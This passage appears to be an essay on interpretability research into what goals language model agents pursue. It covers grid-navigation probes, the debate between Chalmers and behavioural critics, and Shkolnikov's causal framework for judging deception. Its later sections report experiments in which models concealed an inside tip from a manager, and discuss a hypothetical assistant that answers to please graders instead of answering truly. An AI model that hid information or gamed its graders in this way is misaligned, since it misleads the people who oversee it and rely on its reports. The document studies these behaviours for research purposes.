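Activations should be easier to connect with a goal when the goal is simple and known. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) told the model GPT-OSS-20B to move to a marked square on grids of up to 15 by 15 squares, some of them mazes. It generally did well, but made more mistakes on larger and more cluttered grids. Some mistakes looked like signs of another goal. When a grid contained a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went toward the key. Getting the key might have been a separate goal, or the model might have treated the key as useful because keys usually are in games.

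Arghal and colleagues therefore tried to find out how the model represented the grid. Rajcic and Søgaard's probes had failed to identify a network's task from its weights, but Arghal and colleagues used probes on the model's activations. These probes predicted what was on each square and were right about 70% of the time. The predicted positions of the model and the goal were usually within two squares of the true ones. The researchers then worked out the best moves on the map reconstructed from these predictions. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on this map, which suggests that the model was often heading for the goal but represented it in the wrong place.

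That would be a good way to separate a mistaken belief from a missing goal, but the evidence is weaker than the 58% suggests. If the map puts the goal slightly out of place, some wrong moves will look right by luck. The real grid also predicted the model's moves better than the map did (about 87% against 82.5%). Arghal and colleagues attribute this to reducing a blurry map to one position for the goal and one for the model. Allowing several candidate positions made the map more accurate than the real grid, but it also makes more moves count as correct.

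Another probe tested for plans by predicting the model's moves from its activations. It predicted the first move correctly 66% of the time from activations recorded just after the model had reasoned about that move, compared with 25% for guessing. Activations recorded before the reasoning were worse for predicting the next move but better for predicting longer sequences. The probe predicted the first five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing.

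To show that the model uses this information, Arghal and colleagues would have to change it and see the moves change too. When they altered single layers at the points where the probes had worked, the moves stayed the same. The moves changed only when they altered every layer at once, and only at certain places in the text. The researchers therefore leave open whether the model uses the information.

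### Mechanism or behavior first?

Finding the goal square on a model's map with a probe doesn't show that the model wants to go there, because a model that wanted to avoid the square would also need to represent its location. The philosopher David Chalmers argues more generally, in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that knowing which concepts are active in a system isn't enough. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even an observer who knows the whole thought still has to find out whether the system believes it, wants it to be true, or is only supposing it.

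Chalmers wants researchers to build a "thought log" that records such attitudes as they occur. For a chess program, the log might list the goal of winning, the judgment that a certain queen move will probably win, and then the goal of making that move. He traces the project to a disagreement in the 1970s. Davidson asked how an interpreter could work out a stranger's beliefs and desires from his behavior. David Lewis let the interpreter use every physical fact about the stranger, including what went on inside his head. Researchers don't have that much information about any person, but they have nearly all of it about a language model. With a complete theory of what makes something a belief or a desire, they could in principle work out the model's attitudes from its computations.

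There is no such theory yet. Chalmers says that most partial theories rely on what a state carries information about, how the system uses that state, or both. Probes rely mainly on information, and training one requires examples with known answers. Researchers can easily label the squares on a grid, but they have no independent list of models' goals, and Chalmers admits that it isn't obvious how to extend probing to goals. Some researchers try to supply the missing labels by planting objectives in models, but those labels are only as reliable as the planting, so the difficulty remains.

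Friedman (the philosopher, not the economist) and Duede (2026) object to this approach in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. They argue that an internal state can meet the usual conditions for a belief and still be something else. A probe that seems to detect what a model considers true may be detecting what experts widely believe. Or the model may only accept a claim, as a defense lawyer may accept that her client is innocent without believing it. Acceptance varies with the stakes in a way that belief does not, so researchers can only tell them apart by changing the stakes and observing the model's behavior.

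Friedman and Duede borrow an example from neuroscience. Nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather alone, and a biologist has to know that birds fly before she can ask what feathers contribute to flight. They recommend testing across many kinds of conversation, with different tools and histories, using "severe tests" that a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail.

The example of the question-answering assistant supports their argument. Suppose its developers train a probe on the 990 questions without grader errors, to separate true answers from false ones. On those questions, the true answers are exactly the ones that graders accept, so the developers can't tell whether the probe detects truth or grader acceptance. To find out, they again need questions on which the graders are wrong.

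But behavioral evidence has limits too. No set of conversations would reveal that an assistant was looking up its answers in a complete table. Friedman and Duede could reply that this doesn't matter to them, since they mainly want to know how to predict, steer and trust these systems and are willing to set aside whether the systems have mental states. But someone who asks what an agent is after has to consider whether it has mental states.

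The two positions are closer than they sound. Friedman and Duede accept that work on mechanisms is worth doing, and deny only that it provides most of the explanation. Chalmers thinks a probe's findings become more convincing when researchers alter the state it detects and the system's behavior changes to match. The assistant's developers could look for activity that represents "graders would accept this" and change it for one question, without changing whatever represents the truth. If the answer changes, the assistant was using its estimate of the graders' opinion. This is the experiment of Højmark and colleagues, except that the developers change activations instead of using invented documents, and it could also reveal the table.

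A negative result would mean much less, because such interventions often fail for other reasons. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that Opus 4.6 planned to end a couplet with "rabbit", and edited the corresponding text to try to make the couplet end with "mouse" instead. This worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines made little sense.

### Whose objective is it?

Suppose the intervention succeeds, and the developers learn that their assistant's answers depend on what it thinks graders will accept. They would then have evidence of a mechanism. The causal framework of Shkolnikov adds another question, which is where the aim came from. The framework identifies four mistakes that researchers make about deception in language models:

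- *Deferred commitment*: taking a model's later report of a choice as evidence that it had made the choice earlier.
- *Selection misattribution*: taking an output as evidence that the model preferred it, when a random draw picked it.
- *Utility misattribution*: taking a preference for a false answer as a preference for misleading somebody.
- *Emergence misattribution*: taking a deceptive strategy as the model's own, when it came from the prompt or from training.

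Shkolnikov tested each of these on two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. In the first test, a model had to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run contained the same text up to that point, so the model was in the same state each time and could not have made different choices in different runs. When Shkolnikov later asked which option it had chosen, its answers were spread over all ten. An auditor who asks a model about its earlier aim may likewise get an aim that the model came up with only when asked.

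For the second test, Shkolnikov looked at the scores a model gives to possible answers before one is drawn. Sometimes a false answer was drawn even though the model had scored the true one higher. These scores are very simple internal evidence, but they correct a mistake that someone who saw only the output would make.

The third test, which used the trading system Alpha, found something more like real deception. The preference for hiding the inside tip was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen when the manager who received Alpha's report didn't already know about the tip, even though hiding it brought no financial advantage. So the models were sensitive to whether the report could mislead anyone. The effect depended heavily on wording, falling to 8 points in Gemma and 1 in Qwen when the question was framed negatively.

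In the last test, some prompts gave the model a motive for hiding the tip, and others also told it to describe the trade as the result of public analysis. Adding this instruction raised the preference for hiding the tip by another 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen.

Shkolnikov concludes that none of these experiments shows an objective that is the model's own, and knows of no other experiment that does. In every case, the prompt supplied the objective or strategy, the model could have learned it in training, or the surrounding software kept the model working toward it. These sources are enough to explain the behavior, so it is not evidence of anything further. By this standard, an audit with a planted objective could never succeed, because the researchers put the objective there.

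That seems too strict a test of whether a system has an objective, since even an accountant's goals can come from her employer. Shkolnikov credits even a Venus flytrap with objectives of its own because its surroundings don't fully determine its internal state. But the same is true of a trained model, whose weights stay the same from one prompt to the next. If training has made an assistant work out what graders accept and answer accordingly, its behavior is organized to produce answers they accept, whoever is responsible for that.

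The source of the aim still matters to the developers because it affects what they can do about the problem. If the aim comes from the system prompt, they can delete a sentence and test the assistant again, but if it is in the weights, rewriting the prompts won't remove it.
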